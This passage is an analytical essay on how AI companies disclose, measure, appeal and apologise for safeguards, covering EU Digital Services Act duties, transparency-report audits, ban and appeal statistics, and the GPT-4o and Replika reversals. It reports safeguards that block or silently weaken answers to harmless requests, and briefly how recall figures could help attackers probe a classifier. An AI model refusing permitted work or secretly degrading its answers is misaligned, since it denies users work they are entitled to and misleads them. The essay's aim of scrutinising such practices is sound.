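A company that ran such a test would learn how its notices affect people, but everyone else would depend on what it chose to publish. The public had the same problem with social media companies. In May 2018, a coalition of organizations, advocates and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for companies that remove posts or suspend accounts. The coalition wanted companies to publish figures on removals and suspensions, notify each affected user, and offer a robust appeal. Companies could ignore the principles, but the European Union has since written similar demands into law.

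### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, applies to hosting services, which store what users upload. When such a service removes a post, makes it harder to find, cuts off payments or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

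- what the company did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on, including whether someone had reported the post
- whether software found the post or helped make the decision
- the law or the clause in the company's terms that the post broke, and why
- how to contest the decision

Under Article 20, platforms that spread users' posts to the public must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They have to explain the outcome and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

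Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. The report must include the number of complaints, the median time to decide them and how many decisions the company reversed. For automated tools, it must give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms also send a record of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database.

Even if Article 17 applied to every chatbot, it would probably leave out many of the blocks that Fable users complain about. It requires an explanation only when a company restricts someone because their content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. When a pharmacy student asks about the measles virus, Anthropic passes the question to Opus as a precaution, even though the question is legal and within its terms.

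### How far the law reaches chatbots

On August 31, 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act. The extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks the service creates, apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

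The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months ending September 30, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. But most people use ChatGPT mainly to chat, often without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that it is unclear whether the EU will ever designate the chat function separately. They think OpenAI may have to assess the chat function's risks anyway, as a system related to search.

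Designation also brings independent audits and lets approved researchers request data on risks such as harm to users' mental well-being. A researcher might request data on how often OpenAI reroutes distressed users and what happens to them. Designation doesn't entitle a rerouted user to a statement of reasons, because Article 17 covers hosting services, not search engines as such.

The Act applies even less to Claude. Anthropic puts its EU user numbers well below the 45 million threshold. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of its chat service that the company considers within the Act's scope. The report describes the model's training and Anthropic's classifiers as protections that also cover the other parts. On that reading of the Act, a future report could leave out most of Fable's fallbacks. Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covered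 Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot.

### What an audit of social media platforms found

The EU introduced a standard template for transparency reports in July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first reports that used the template with 630 million statements of reasons in the public database. Both sources cover the second half of 2025, so their totals should roughly match. The table shows each source's total for actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms.

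| Platform | In the public database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

Records also arrived late. TikTok sent nothing to the database on 36 days, and half of X's records took more than a month to arrive. Some figures were hard to believe, such as Google's report of 47 million monthly YouTube users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier studies that Trujillo and colleagues cite found that platforms mostly gave a breach of their terms as the reason, without naming the rule broken.

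A high accuracy figure can be misleading. YouTube reported that its automated tools for user content had an accuracy of 98.9%, the share of all decisions that were right, but a recall of 0.15%, the share of rule-breaking content that the tools caught. If about 1% of content breaks the rules, a tool that flags almost nothing will be right about 99% of the time.

AI companies could also mislead people in the opposite direction. The hypothetical classifier described earlier has 99% accuracy and 99% recall, but its precision, the share of flagged sessions that are dangerous, is only 0.1%. A company could truthfully publish the first two figures without revealing that nearly all the sessions it flagged were harmless.

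Critics of transparency reports worry that companies can use them to look open without letting anyone check the contents. For example, Trujillo and colleagues gave X's report 4.67 out of 5 for quality, a score that only Facebook and Instagram matched, but gave X's database records the lowest possible score of 1.

The reply is that the researchers could find these faults only because the law required two records of the same decisions. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* argues that the shared categories allow such consistency checks. The audit supports both sides, because publishing the data exposed the problems but didn't fix them. It also suggests that a total is much more useful when outsiders can compare it with something, which they rarely can for AI safeguards.

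### What AI companies publish

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for banned accounts and appeals every six months. The earliest figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and those for the first half of 2025 come from *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). For the second half, the company's January 2026 edition gives the number of bans, and the campaign site No AI Lockout reproduces the appeal totals. The latest figures are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

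| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The totals also combine bans for misuse with bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, and the mix may have changed. Anthropic could settle much of this by splitting the figures by the reason for the ban.

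OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for banned accounts, appeals or blocked requests. Its EU reports cover enforcement and complaints, but only for users in the EU. According to the *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a reader who took that category literally would overestimate how many people lost access.

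OpenAI's 2024 EU report has a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error, but it gives no error rate. OpenAI reports that a new version of its moderation model scored 42% better on an internal test. Like Anthropic's 85% drop in biology fallbacks, this figure shows how much the system improved, but not how well it now performs.

None of these pages gives the number of requests that safeguards blocked, or the share of those requests that were harmless. A Claude user, who will probably never be banned, can look up how many accounts Anthropic banned but not how often its safeguards wrongly block questions about biology.

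### Estimating mistakes from successful appeals

Successful appeals give a rough idea of how often a company wrongly bans people. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, two simple assumptions lead to very different answers:

- If successful appeals revealed every mistake, 42,000 of 11.4 million bans were wrong, or about 0.4%.
- If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as people who did, 10.6% of bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million.

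The second estimate is probably too high, because people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Someone who opened 5,000 fake accounts is unlikely to appeal 5,000 bans. The first is probably too low, because some innocent people give up or move to another product. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a company that rejected every appeal would appear never to have banned anyone wrongly.

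Reversal rates are hard to compare across companies. Maynard, in *DSA appeals do they work*, calculates that very large platforms reversed about 39% of the complaints they decided in the EU, and calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate". Anthropic's lower rate doesn't mean its decisions are several times as accurate, because the platforms' figures include decisions on individual posts while Anthropic's cover only bans, and each company sets its own standard for reversing a decision.

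Outside review means companies don't grade themselves, but its results can still be biased. Appeals Centre Europe, which hears disputes about social media decisions, overturned the platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But some of those users won because the platform never sent the content, which shows a lack of cooperation but not necessarily a wrong decision. People who take a dispute that far also probably have stronger cases than average.

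A random sample would work better. If independent reviewers examined 2,000 bans chosen at random and found 3% of them wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 2.3% and 3.7%, assuming the reviewers were right. The company would learn about people who never appealed, and it could use the same method for blocked requests.

### How the choice of denominator misleads

If a chatbot has 1,000 equally active users, and every session falls back to a weaker model for the 50 who are biologists but never for anyone else, the overall fallback rate is 5%, which doesn't match any user's experience.

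Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, could mean that a small group can't use the model for its work, or that most people occasionally get a minor interruption. If fallbacks occurred at random across all users at a rate of 5%, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A company would offer vetted access in the first case and build a more accurate classifier in the second.

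Counting requests instead of sessions makes the rate look much smaller. If each session has 40 requests and one session in 20 has a single request that triggers the safeguard, the rate is 5% of sessions but 0.125% of requests. Counting requests would also understate the effect in the Claude apps, because the conversation stays on Opus, the weaker model, after a fallback. If the flagged request comes halfway through, Opus may write 20 of the 40 answers. Users would learn more from the share of answers that Opus wrote.

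According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable fall back on roughly 8% of tasks in a set of 10 tests, a far lower rate than Vals AI saw on its biology and cybersecurity questions. These results and Anthropic's own figure can all be correct, because each covers a different set of tasks.

Combined figures for several products can hide similar differences. Anthropic reported its 85% drop in biology fallbacks "across our product surfaces". If fallbacks fell from 9,000 to 900 in the app and from 1,000 to 600 in the API, the total would fall by 85%, but API developers would see a drop of only 40%. They therefore need a separate figure for the API.

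A false positive rate depends as much on what counts as a mistake as on the denominator. In its August post, Anthropic first limited false positives to content outside the classifier's scope, but later used the term for very low-risk requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks on purpose. Counting these deliberate blocks could make the rate several times as high.

Outsiders can produce some of the missing figures. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 ordinary exam questions and listed the ones it blocked, including a high school question about how cells use the energy from electrons. Exam questions are useful tests because anyone can see that they are harmless and rerun them after an update. But like other benchmarks, they are a poor guide to everyday use.

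### Appealing as a chat user

Claude users can report a mistaken block, but this differs from an appeal, in which a reviewer reconsiders a particular decision and the user gets an answer. A nurse who reports a block by pressing a feedback button will probably never learn whether anyone agreed with her.

A toxicologist who studies snake venom might go through these steps, based on Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*:

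1. Fable passes her question to Opus. She can report the block as a mistake, but Anthropic's appeals page offers no review of a single blocked request.
2. Anthropic warns her that her prompts seem to break its rules. She can email the company to explain her situation.
3. Anthropic bans her account. She has to log in with that account to reach the appeal form. She can delete the account from the same screen and may be able to export her data, though Anthropic can restrict this depending on the violation.
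4. She waits. Anthropic gives no deadline and warns that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch.
5. The company lifts the ban or leaves it in place. It doesn't promise to explain its decision.

To appeal, a ChatGPT user would email OpenAI or contact its support team. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" notify people of its reasons when it acts against them, and "may" reassess the decision if they appeal, but it does promise to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* says the company aims to review appeals within 10 business days, but will follow up only if it needs more information or has more to share. A user who hears nothing can't tell whether OpenAI has rejected the appeal or hasn't read it yet.

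A company can also offer a form that works poorly. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, describes a test in which its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's EU form to report harmful ChatGPT answers. The test was small and covered reports of harmful content, not appeals, but it suggests that regulators should try these forms themselves.

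### Appealing as a developer

Developers have to answer for what other people type. Consider a company that runs a homework helper on the Claude API, where pupils writing detective stories keep asking about poisons:

1. The API blocks some of the requests.
2. The developer records the time, the refusal category and an anonymous pupil number for every block.
3. Anthropic sends a warning. It bases API warnings on activity across the whole account, so a few persistent pupils could trigger one for everybody.
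4. The developer checks the records. If one pupil is responsible for most of the blocks, the developer can suspend that pupil. If the blocks are spread across a whole class with the same assignment, the developer can email Anthropic and explain.
5. If Anthropic pauses the organization for unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can click a button to request a review.

The pupils cannot appeal to Anthropic because they have no account with it. They depend on the developer, who may not think one blocked question is worth appealing. The developer's records also provide an independent count of blocked requests, so several large customers could combine theirs to check a rate that Anthropic published, much as Trujillo and colleagues compared reports with the database.

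### Whether a single blocked request needs an appeal

A ban can cut someone off from months of work, so it deserves a proper review. The case for reviewing single blocked requests is weaker. A ruling in 10 business days is useless to a student with an exam tomorrow, and the burden of reviewing every complaint by hand could outweigh the harm the blocks cause.

But the user could benefit from quickly learning whether the company meant to block the request. If the block was a mistake, the company could send the request to the stronger model. If it was deliberate, the company could point the user to vetted access. A slower, more accurate classifier could handle most of these appeals within seconds, and people could check a random sample. Attackers would appeal too, so the company would have to limit appeals per account and give only the category in its answer. For weapons topics, it might also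 require a person to approve any reversal.

### A minimum set of figures

An AI company could report the effects of a safeguard in a short table, with separate versions for its app, coding tool and API. The example below uses invented numbers for a biology safeguard over three months.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Requests checked | 200 million |
| Requests blocked or passed to a weaker model | 400,000 (0.2%) |
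| Answers that the weaker model wrote as a result | 2.4 million (1.2%) |
| Users affected at least once | 150,000 of 5 million (3%) |
| Life scientists affected at least once | 18,000 of 20,000 (90%) |
| Random sample of blocked requests | 2,000 |
| Harmless requests in the sample that the company meant to block | 1,500 (75%) |
| Harmless requests in the sample that it blocked by mistake | 440 (22%) |
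| Appeals decided | 5,400 |
| Successful appeals | 1,900 (35%) |
| Median time to decide an appeal | 2 days |

Readers could calculate the false positive rate under either definition. Almost all of the 200 million requests are harmless, so dividing by the total is accurate enough:

- Counting only mistakes: 0.22 × 400,000 ÷ 200 million ≈ 0.04%
- Counting every harmless request that was blocked: 0.97 × 400,000 ÷ 200 million ≈ 0.19%

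Both rates look tiny, so the row for life scientists matters most. A company won't know every user's profession, but it could ask users to volunteer it or use the organizations that have applied for vetted access as its sample. Either group would differ somewhat from life scientists as a whole, so the company should state how it chose the group.

The sample needs the most care. Reviewers have to read people's requests, so the company should remove names and obtain any consent its privacy rules require. If many users refuse consent, the sample will no longer be random. Reviewers will also sometimes mistake a disguised attack for an honest question, so two people could judge each request separately, and the company could publish how often they disagreed.

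The table leaves out how many dangerous requests the safeguard misses. In the EU's template, social media platforms report recall, the share of violations they catch, but the same figure could help someone attack a weapons classifier. An attacker who knew that one attempt in 100 gets through would know roughly how long to keep trying. The company could give the figure to a regulator or an independent auditor instead of publishing it. The auditor could also draw the random sample, so that the company doesn't choose which of its mistakes to count.

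## Apologies and reversals

Once a company knows how often a safeguard gets in the way of harmless work, it has to decide whether to apologize, and for what. It could be sorry for any of four things:

- The safeguard itself. The company no longer thinks it should restrict this work, so it lifts the restriction.
- The safeguard's errors. For example, a biology classifier blocked a question about a computer virus, and the company retrains it.
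- The cost to innocent users. The classifier worked as intended, but a vaccine researcher still lost an afternoon.
- The way the company introduced or concealed the safeguard. Customers had no warning, or no notice when it acted.

A vague apology lets readers draw different conclusions about what the company will change. A virologist who reads "we're sorry about our biology safeguards" might expect access next week, when the company only meant that it would fix the computer virus problem.

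### Apologizing for a safeguard the company means to keep

People usually take "I'm sorry" to mean that the speaker would act differently next time. If a company apologizes for blocking virology questions and then blocks the next one, the apology sounds false.

The company can acknowledge that a restriction inconveniences users without pretending to regret the decision. It could write, "We block most virology questions, including many from people doing valuable work. We are keeping this limit because detailed answers could help someone make a weapon. We know it slows you down, and we are opening applications for research access." A virologist may still be angry but will know what to expect.

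Errors are easier to admit. Goldman reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month before it launched Fable 5, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". He conceded that the classifiers were wrong too often but did not suggest that Anthropic should remove them.

### Competence, integrity and denial

Whether an apology restores trust depends partly on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of a job interview and asked them to act as the manager hiring a tax accountant. In the video, the recruiter told the applicant that people at her previous firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. Others heard her accused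 of doing it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologized and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

Apologizing generally worked better after the competence failure, and denying worked better after the integrity failure. The difference appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in how competent they thought she was or their general willingness to take a risk on her.

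Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. People know that a skilled accountant can make a mistake, so they infer little about an accountant's skill from one bad tax return. But they assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so they consider an accountant dishonest if she falsifies even one, and an apology confirms that she did.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. When the ruling was guilty, students trusted her more on average, across both kinds of failure, if she had apologized than if she had denied the accusation. But when she had falsified the return on purpose, they trusted her almost as much after a denial as after an apology on most of the measures. Neither response seems to have restored trust to its level before the accusation.

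Companies may benefit from denial too. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017) reports this result from an experiment on a company accused of corruption.

None of this justifies lying. The students' judgments are also a poor guide to how much a lie would harm an AI company, because they judged a stranger once, while customers can keep testing a product for months and compare what they find.

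### What an apology should contain

*An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) divides an apology into six components: expressing regret, explaining what went wrong, accepting responsibility, promising to do better, offering to repair the damage and asking for forgiveness. The study presented these to people singly and in combination. Apologies with more components worked better. The most important components were accepting responsibility, explaining the failure and offering repair, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*.

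*The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016) reports that participants were again less willing to accept an apology for a failure of integrity than for one of competence, although the value of each component was the same for both kinds of failure. The situation was invented, which may have made participants more forgiving. The Association for Psychological Science describes research by De Cremer and colleagues, who found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. A company that asks users whether they would like an apology could therefore overestimate how much good the apology would do.

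### Late Uber rides and repeated apologies

The best evidence on what customers do after an apology comes from a 2017 experiment with 1.5 million Uber riders in six of the company's largest markets, reported in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019). A ride counted as late if it was among the latest 5% in its city, which usually meant arriving 10–15 minutes or more after the estimate. Uber's data suggested that riders spent 5–10% less after a late ride than similar riders who had arrived on time.

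An hour after a late ride, Uber emailed some riders one of three apologies, with or without a $5 coupon. Others received only the coupon, and a control group received nothing. Halperin and colleagues then tracked everyone's spending for 84 days.

The coupon alone raised spending by about 1.5% in the first week, even after subtracting its cost to Uber. The apologies alone had no clear effect that week, and their estimated effect became slightly negative over time. The apology that promised improvement did worst, and after 84 days, riders who received it without a coupon had spent about 1.4% less than the control group, though that estimate is uncertain.

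Some riders then had a second or third late ride, and Uber apologized again to a random half of them. Among riders who had three late rides, those who got a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who got only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues suggest that riders treat an apology as a promise, so the next late ride breaks a promise as well as wasting their time.

The written apologies may have done badly in this experiment partly because people opened only about 30% of the emails. Halperin and colleagues also cite a study of an auction site, where an apology was better than money at getting customers to change a bad rating. The seller offered the money in return for the change, so customers may have seen it as a bribe.

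A safeguard that blocks virology questions is working as planned, unlike a late Uber ride, and it will block the next question too. If every notice apologizes, a biologist could receive more apologies in a morning than an Uber rider gets in a year. By early 2026, most chatbot refusals no longer opened with an apology, and the Uber results suggest that little was lost. Companies should apologize only for failures they can stop repeating.

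### Anthropic's apology, part by part

In June 2026, Anthropic apologized for Fable 5's hidden safeguard in a short statement to the press and a longer post on X, which Willison reproduces.

In its post, Anthropic wrote that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and was sorry for "not getting the balance right". Anthropic accepted responsibility but didn't describe what it had done. Someone who had missed the controversy would learn from the post that some safeguards had been invisible, but not that Anthropic had deliberately weakened people's answers. The clearest sentence, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why," at least shows that the company was apologizing for the secrecy and not for the restriction.

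Halperin and colleagues define an "excuse" as an apology that blames outside factors. Anthropic's explanation doesn't fit that definition, because the company was explaining its own choice to hide the safeguard. But the motives it gave were flattering. It said it wanted to release Fable "quickly and safely" with few false positives, and it didn't respond to the suspicion that it also wanted to slow its competitors. Anyone who shared that suspicion could reasonably dismiss the explanation as an excuse.

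The press statement is more open to that charge. In it, Anthropic called building these safeguards "a complex technical challenge", which may explain why a classifier makes mistakes but not why the company kept the classifier's effects secret.

The remedy was the best part because its promises were specific and testable. Users would see the fallback to Opus "every time it happens", and the API would return a reason. Any developer could check this by sending Fable a question about training large models.

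However, they covered only future requests. Neither version offered anything to people whose answers Anthropic had already weakened, or told those people that they had been affected. If the company had kept records, it could have sent each organization a list of its affected requests and refunded them. Anthropic estimated that few organizations were involved, so this wouldn't have taken a huge amount of work.

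Anthropic warned of more false positives, but only in the press statement. The warning was useful because people should know when a fix has a drawback. However, the company linked the false positives to refining its classifiers for "new threats", when the immediate cause was its decision to make the safeguard visible. A programmer would have understood the tradeoff better from a sentence like "Showing you when this safeguard acts means we have to block more harmless requests."

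Neither version included a way to complain. A company that has just predicted more mistakes should tell people where to report them. Anthropic also made no promise against hiding another safeguard, although the sentence about visibility comes close.

### Whether concealment is a failure of integrity

Words like "tradeoff" and "balance" describe an error of judgment, which is a failure of competence. Anthropic's critics accused it of something worse, acting in secret. Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage", and Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion", according to Goldman. These reactions came before the apology, so they show what it had to address but not how well it worked.

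Kim and colleagues' experiments used the same false tax return in every version and changed only how it was described. People who accepted Anthropic's description would probably have found the apology adequate, while people who accepted Lambert's would have wanted much more.

Lambert's description fits better. Anthropic knew it was giving people weaker answers and chose not to tell them, so it did not do this by accident. Its best defense is that it had published the policy in the system card, though that did little for customers who hadn't read it.

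According to the research, if users saw the secrecy as dishonest, the apology would help only a little, and months of good behavior would count for less than the original act. The suspicion in November 2026 fits this prediction, though it may have had other causes.

The experiments also suggest that people might have responded better to a denial than to an apology, but Anthropic couldn't deny a policy it had published. After its April promise never to intentionally degrade its models, another promise is worth less than something users can check, such as a notice that appears whenever they send a test request.

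### How OpenAI removed GPT-4o twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

The router that came with GPT-5 chose a model for each request and wasn't a safeguard. Sam Altman said the old menu of models was a "very confusing mess". *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) also cites experts who describe economic reasons for routing. Some of the models behind the router were weaker and cheaper than others, and users quickly suspected that OpenAI was saving money at their expense.

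Three days later, Altman said GPT-4o would return. He wrote that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake", as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Users who read only the word "mistake" may have thought GPT-4o was safe from retirement. But Altman apparently conceded only that the removal was too sudden, which left OpenAI free to retire the model later with more warning.

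OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after 15 days' notice. Platformer had recommended at least several months. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI (2026) said that it had improved the newer models' personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among subscribers was higher. Even 0.1% is a lot of people, since it amounts to 100,000 of every 100 million daily users. OpenAI acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would "feel frustrating for some users" but didn't apologize, which was consistent with its intention to keep the decision.

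Safety may have played some part in GPT-4o's retirement. OpenAI had listed less emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5, and Wu quotes an OpenAI employee who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that attachment is a safety concern when it leads users to fight a model's retirement. OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its announcement. If it was one, users deserved to know, because better personality settings in a newer model don't address a concern about dependence.

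### What GPT-4o's defenders asked for

Two studies analyzed posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from August 6–14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both.

Lai also found that about 28% of posts that mentioned losing a choice protested in terms of users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that didn't. Among 31 posts with words like "forced", the figure was 52%. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Some of the link with protest is unsurprising, because Lai's definition of rights-based protest includes complaints about choice. Still, it suggests that a company could reduce some of the anger by leaving people an option, even a temporary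 one.

Wu's much larger study used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 into categories. About 27,600 of the posts contained a specific demand. In 46% of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or otherwise take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted to keep GPT-4o or get it back. Users asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only about 1%, whereas Uber's riders responded more to money than to words.

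Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026. People protested more than they had after the sudden removal in August 2025, even though OpenAI had given notice and reasons this time. This doesn't mean the notice backfired, because the February loss looked permanent and the movement had had six months to grow. But while notice gives people time to prepare for a loss, they may still object to it.

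Both studies cover committed protesters. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's 6,270 accounts posted about 10 times each. People who quietly moved to another chatbot would be missing from both. Wu has only partly checked the reliability of the coding and hasn't yet tested the categories of demands.

### Replika and erotic roleplay

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion, which many users treat as a romantic partner. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes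 what followed.

Replika companions that had flirted with their users the day before began answering, "let's change the subject." Users reportedly didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Many wrote that they felt heartbroken and rejected, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. About seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before February 1 switch back to their original companions.

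De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 users, who felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. They recruited these users from Reddit groups about the app, so casual users probably feel less strongly. They also compared posts in Replika's online community before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health.

The removal had a real safety motive, because the regulator was concerned about children. But stronger age checks addressed that concern more directly than taking the feature from adults in every country. The partial return is harder to explain as a safety measure, since the date someone joined doesn't indicate their age. It does make commercial sense, because people who had paid for the feature were the most likely to cancel.

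A better argument for treating existing users differently is that letting them keep a feature while withholding it from new users spares them a painful loss and stops more people from becoming attached. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that the time to regulate a model's behavior is before attachment to it becomes widespread. Exempting existing users could suit a companion app, where the main risk is to the user. It would be absurd for a weapons safeguard, since an attacker who had signed up early would keep full access.

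### Whether reversals teach users to protest

All three companies gave way, but they gave back different things.

| Company | Time until the company gave way | What users got back | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | About 7 weeks | Erotic roleplay, for people who had joined before February 1 | The removal, for people who joined later |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | 3 days | GPT-4o, for paying users | GPT-5 as the default |
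| Anthropic, June 2026 | Less than 2 days | A notice when the safeguard acts | The restriction |

Users who joined the August 2025 protest learned that a few days of angry posts could bring back a model. This may be why the 2026 protest was larger, though it could also have grown for other reasons. OpenAI retired the model on schedule despite the 2026 protest, so users may no longer believe that protesting works.

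Giving way to protest is riskier with a misuse safeguard, because the people it protects don't know that it protects them. Every programmer whose debugging request triggers a fallback has a reason to complain, but patients won't post about an attack on their hospital that never happened. Attackers can also complain while posing as researchers. A company that loosened its safeguards whenever complaints were loud enough would gradually stop protecting people who aren't its customers.

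Never giving way would also be a mistake. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change things). Public protest becomes more likely when leaving is hard and people have few other ways to be heard. If users can report a mistaken block and see that enough reports lead to a fix, they have less need to protest publicly.

A company can also make its reversals depend on evidence. It could announce in advance that it will narrow a safeguard if reviewers find that more than 20% of a random sample of blocks were mistakes. If it later narrows the safeguard, it should cite the measured error rate, not the outcry. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o after "clear feedback" from some subscribers who needed more time to move their work. That was a good reason, but a reader could easily conclude that loud complaints had caused the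 reversal.

None of this is a reason to resist complaints about secrecy. If users learn that protesting against a hidden safeguard gets the company to notify them about it, that is good for everyone, and the company still keeps the safeguard.

### Correcting the manner and keeping the safeguard

Anthropic could have separated the secrecy from the restriction more clearly by stating what it was sorry for and what it wasn't. A fuller apology might have read:

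> Since June 9, we have given weaker answers to some requests about developing AI models without telling the people who sent them. We did this on purpose, and it was wrong. We are sorry. We will send each affected organization a list of those requests and refund them. From now on, we will tell you whenever a safeguard blocks, reroutes or weakens your answer. We are keeping the limit because we worry about speeding up developers who may lack comparable safeguards. We are not apologizing for the limit itself, though many of you think it is wrong. Because it is now visible, it will block more harmless requests. You can report these with the feedback button. By July 11, we will publish the number of mistakes we have found.

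The list, the refund and the date are invented. The first paragraph might reduce trust in the company at first, because it confirms that the act was deliberate. But the company had already made that public in the system card, and a plain admission leaves users with nothing worse to discover later. An attacker could learn from the list of requests which old prompts the safeguard had caught, but anyone who sent those prompts again would learn the same thing from the new notices.
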